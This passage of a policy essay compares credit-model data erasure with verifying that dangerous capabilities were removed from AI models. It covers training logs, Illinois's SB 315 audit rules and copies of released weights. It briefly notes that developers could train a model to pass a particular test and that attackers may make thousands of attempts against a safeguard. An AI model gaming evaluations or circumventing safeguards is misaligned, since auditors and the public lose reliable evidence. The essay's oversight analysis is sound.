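Records are still necessary because a test can't show that the model the auditor examined is the one customers use, and it can't easily show whether the developer trained the model to fail that particular test. A log can also settle narrow claims, such as whether a specific dataset went into a training run, if the log is complete and someone outside the company can check it.

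*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a detailed log of this kind. It is meant to check whether companies have slowed their research on more capable models, but parts of it would also suit checks on capability removal. Each research job would have an entry listing its owner, time, chips, code and datasets. When someone uses a finished model, the log would record whether the output feeds into training. An auditor could use that field to find new models trained on an old model's answers. Training on another model's answers is also how a copied credit model can keep the influence of deleted records.

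The log would be too coarse to catch someone restoring a capability. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit its error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That is accurate enough to tell whether a company has halved its research. But when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore biology knowledge, they used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training had, so a successful attempt could easily fall within the 6% error.

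Companies would also publish descriptions of, say, 30 projects outside capabilities research, picked at random and weighted by the computing they used. If a secret run accounted for 0.05% of that computing, the sample would include it only about 1.5% of the time. Training records can therefore support a claim that a capability is gone but can't establish it alone, so the lesson from finance carries over in part.

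### Reviewers with access and authority

Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank's validators have the standing to get a model changed. But the guidance excludes generative AI and leaves each bank to decide what controls those systems need.

An Illinois law, SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It applies to companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had over $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, the year before. The requirement starts in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

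Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Bank validators, by contrast, often work for the bank whose models they review. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor who needs to run weeks of further training on a model could argue that the weights are reasonably necessary, but the Act doesn't make this explicit.

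Under the Act, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on its safety framework, the document in which it sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act does not require the auditor to check whether a capability is gone. If the developer promises in its framework to remove knowledge of certain pathogens and test whether the knowledge returns, the auditor can check that it did both. If the developer promises only to train the model to refuse, it has fewer commitments to fail, and the auditor may never examine what the weights contain.

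An auditor who finds a problem describes it and recommends improvements, and the developer publishes the report with redactions within 30 days. The auditor can't order a change or delay a release. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every 13 minutes last quarter, and later violations can cost $3 million each. Publicity may matter more than the fines, especially if the auditor's report lists the tests the developer skipped.

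Some capable models will fall outside the Act. Its threshold counts reinforcement learning and other later training, and backslashN (2026), in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figures count these too. Most of this year's Claude models are therefore below the threshold. The framework has to cover only models above it, so a company could have to be audited because of one large model, but the audit could leave out its smaller ones. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said this threshold alone can miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of $10^{25}$ since June.

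The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes model outputs whose information is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. This is reasonable for a single textbook fact, but it is less clear how the exclusion applies when a model combines ten published facts into an unpublished plan.

Supporters of outside audits often look to finance. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, says in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that AI auditors will act like financial accounting firms. But an accountant can compare a company's books with its bank's statements, while an AI auditor will depend mostly on the developer's own material. Accountants also have settled rules. SB 315 refers to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has agreed how much further training a model should withstand before a developer may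 call a capability removed. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

A weak audit could make things worse. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a developer could cite a clean report as proof of safety even if the auditor had checked only paperwork. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though her firm sells AI assessments.

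AI developers may voluntarily give reviewers more access. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would be close to the access a bank's validators have, but Anthropic could withdraw it. The lesson that reviewers need both access and authority fits AI well, and the Illinois audits provide much more access than authority.

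### Copies and released weights

A company that swears it has deleted a model can only vouch for the copies it knows about. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of copies may exist on computers it doesn't know about. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a memory stick. If the developer later publishes an unlearned version, anyone who kept the original can still use it.

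An old copy of a language model can also stay useful for longer than the scoring model that South Korea ordered Alipay to destroy. The scoring model needed fresh data on each user, but instructions for growing a pathogen don't go out of date in the same way.

This lesson applies less strongly when the developer has only ever run the model on its own servers. The developer can restrict who has access to the weights and record every transfer, so its report of deletion deserves more trust. Someone could still steal the weights, and the public might not find out. SB 315 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury.

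The lesson applies fully to published models. The developer has to remove the capability before release, because neither a deletion order nor a sworn report can recall the copies.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A lender can list the erasure requests it has received, so an auditor can check 300 at random and estimate how many failed overall. Nobody can list all the ways to get dangerous help from a model, so 300 test attacks aren't a random sample of what attackers will try. If all 300 fail, the tester has learned only about those attacks, and a failure rate calculated with the same statistics would look precise but mean very little.

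Some users will also try hard to restore what an AI developer removed, whereas a borrower has no reason to put a stranger's deleted default back into a credit model. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.1% chance of working, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Payment firms know this problem better than lenders do, because fraudsters constantly probe their models. But fraudsters want to avoid detection, and restoring an erased account to the training data wouldn't usually help them do that.

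Lenders eventually learn from repayments whether removing data damaged their model. An AI developer may not find out when someone misuses its model, and it needs to know before an attack whether removing a capability worked.

### Is finance a poor guide?

Finance may offer few lessons about verifying removal because financial firms seem to verify it rarely. Bank guidance in the US and Britain doesn't cover verification, and nobody appears to have confirmed publicly that Alipay destroyed its model. Some firms may run checks privately, but most of the evidence that removal works comes from researchers using public datasets.

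An AI laboratory shouldn't copy a bank's erasure procedures and assume they verify removal. Research on erasing data from credit models is still useful, because these models are simple enough for researchers to compare the result of each method with a model retrained without the data and find where the method fails.

Most lenders can retrain a credit model cheaply, so the cost of computing can't explain why they don't check whether data has been erased. A better explanation, from Lin and colleagues, is that users can't see whether a company has removed their data, while thorough unlearning can make its model less accurate and less profitable. The researchers cite the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which kept people's personal data after they explicitly asked the company to delete it. AI developers have similar incentives, and the removal of a capability is harder to verify than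 the erasure of data. Better tests probably won't change developers' behavior unless someone with authority requires them to use the tests.

| Claim | Evidence in finance | Fit to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Removal needs a reference model | Strong: lenders can retrain ordinary models in seconds | Partial: affordable at small scale, but the developer has to guess what to leave out |
| Other inputs can reveal a deleted one | Strong in models, mixed in lending markets | Good as a warning: stronger models may rebuild more |
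| Final behaviour is weak evidence without records | Strong for single records | Partial: records help, but testing has to come first |
| Reviewers need access and authority | Moderate: validators have both, but seldom look for erased data | Good: Illinois auditors will get access but little authority |
| A sworn deletion report can miss copies | Moderate: mostly from cases outside finance | Very good for released weights, weaker for hosted models |
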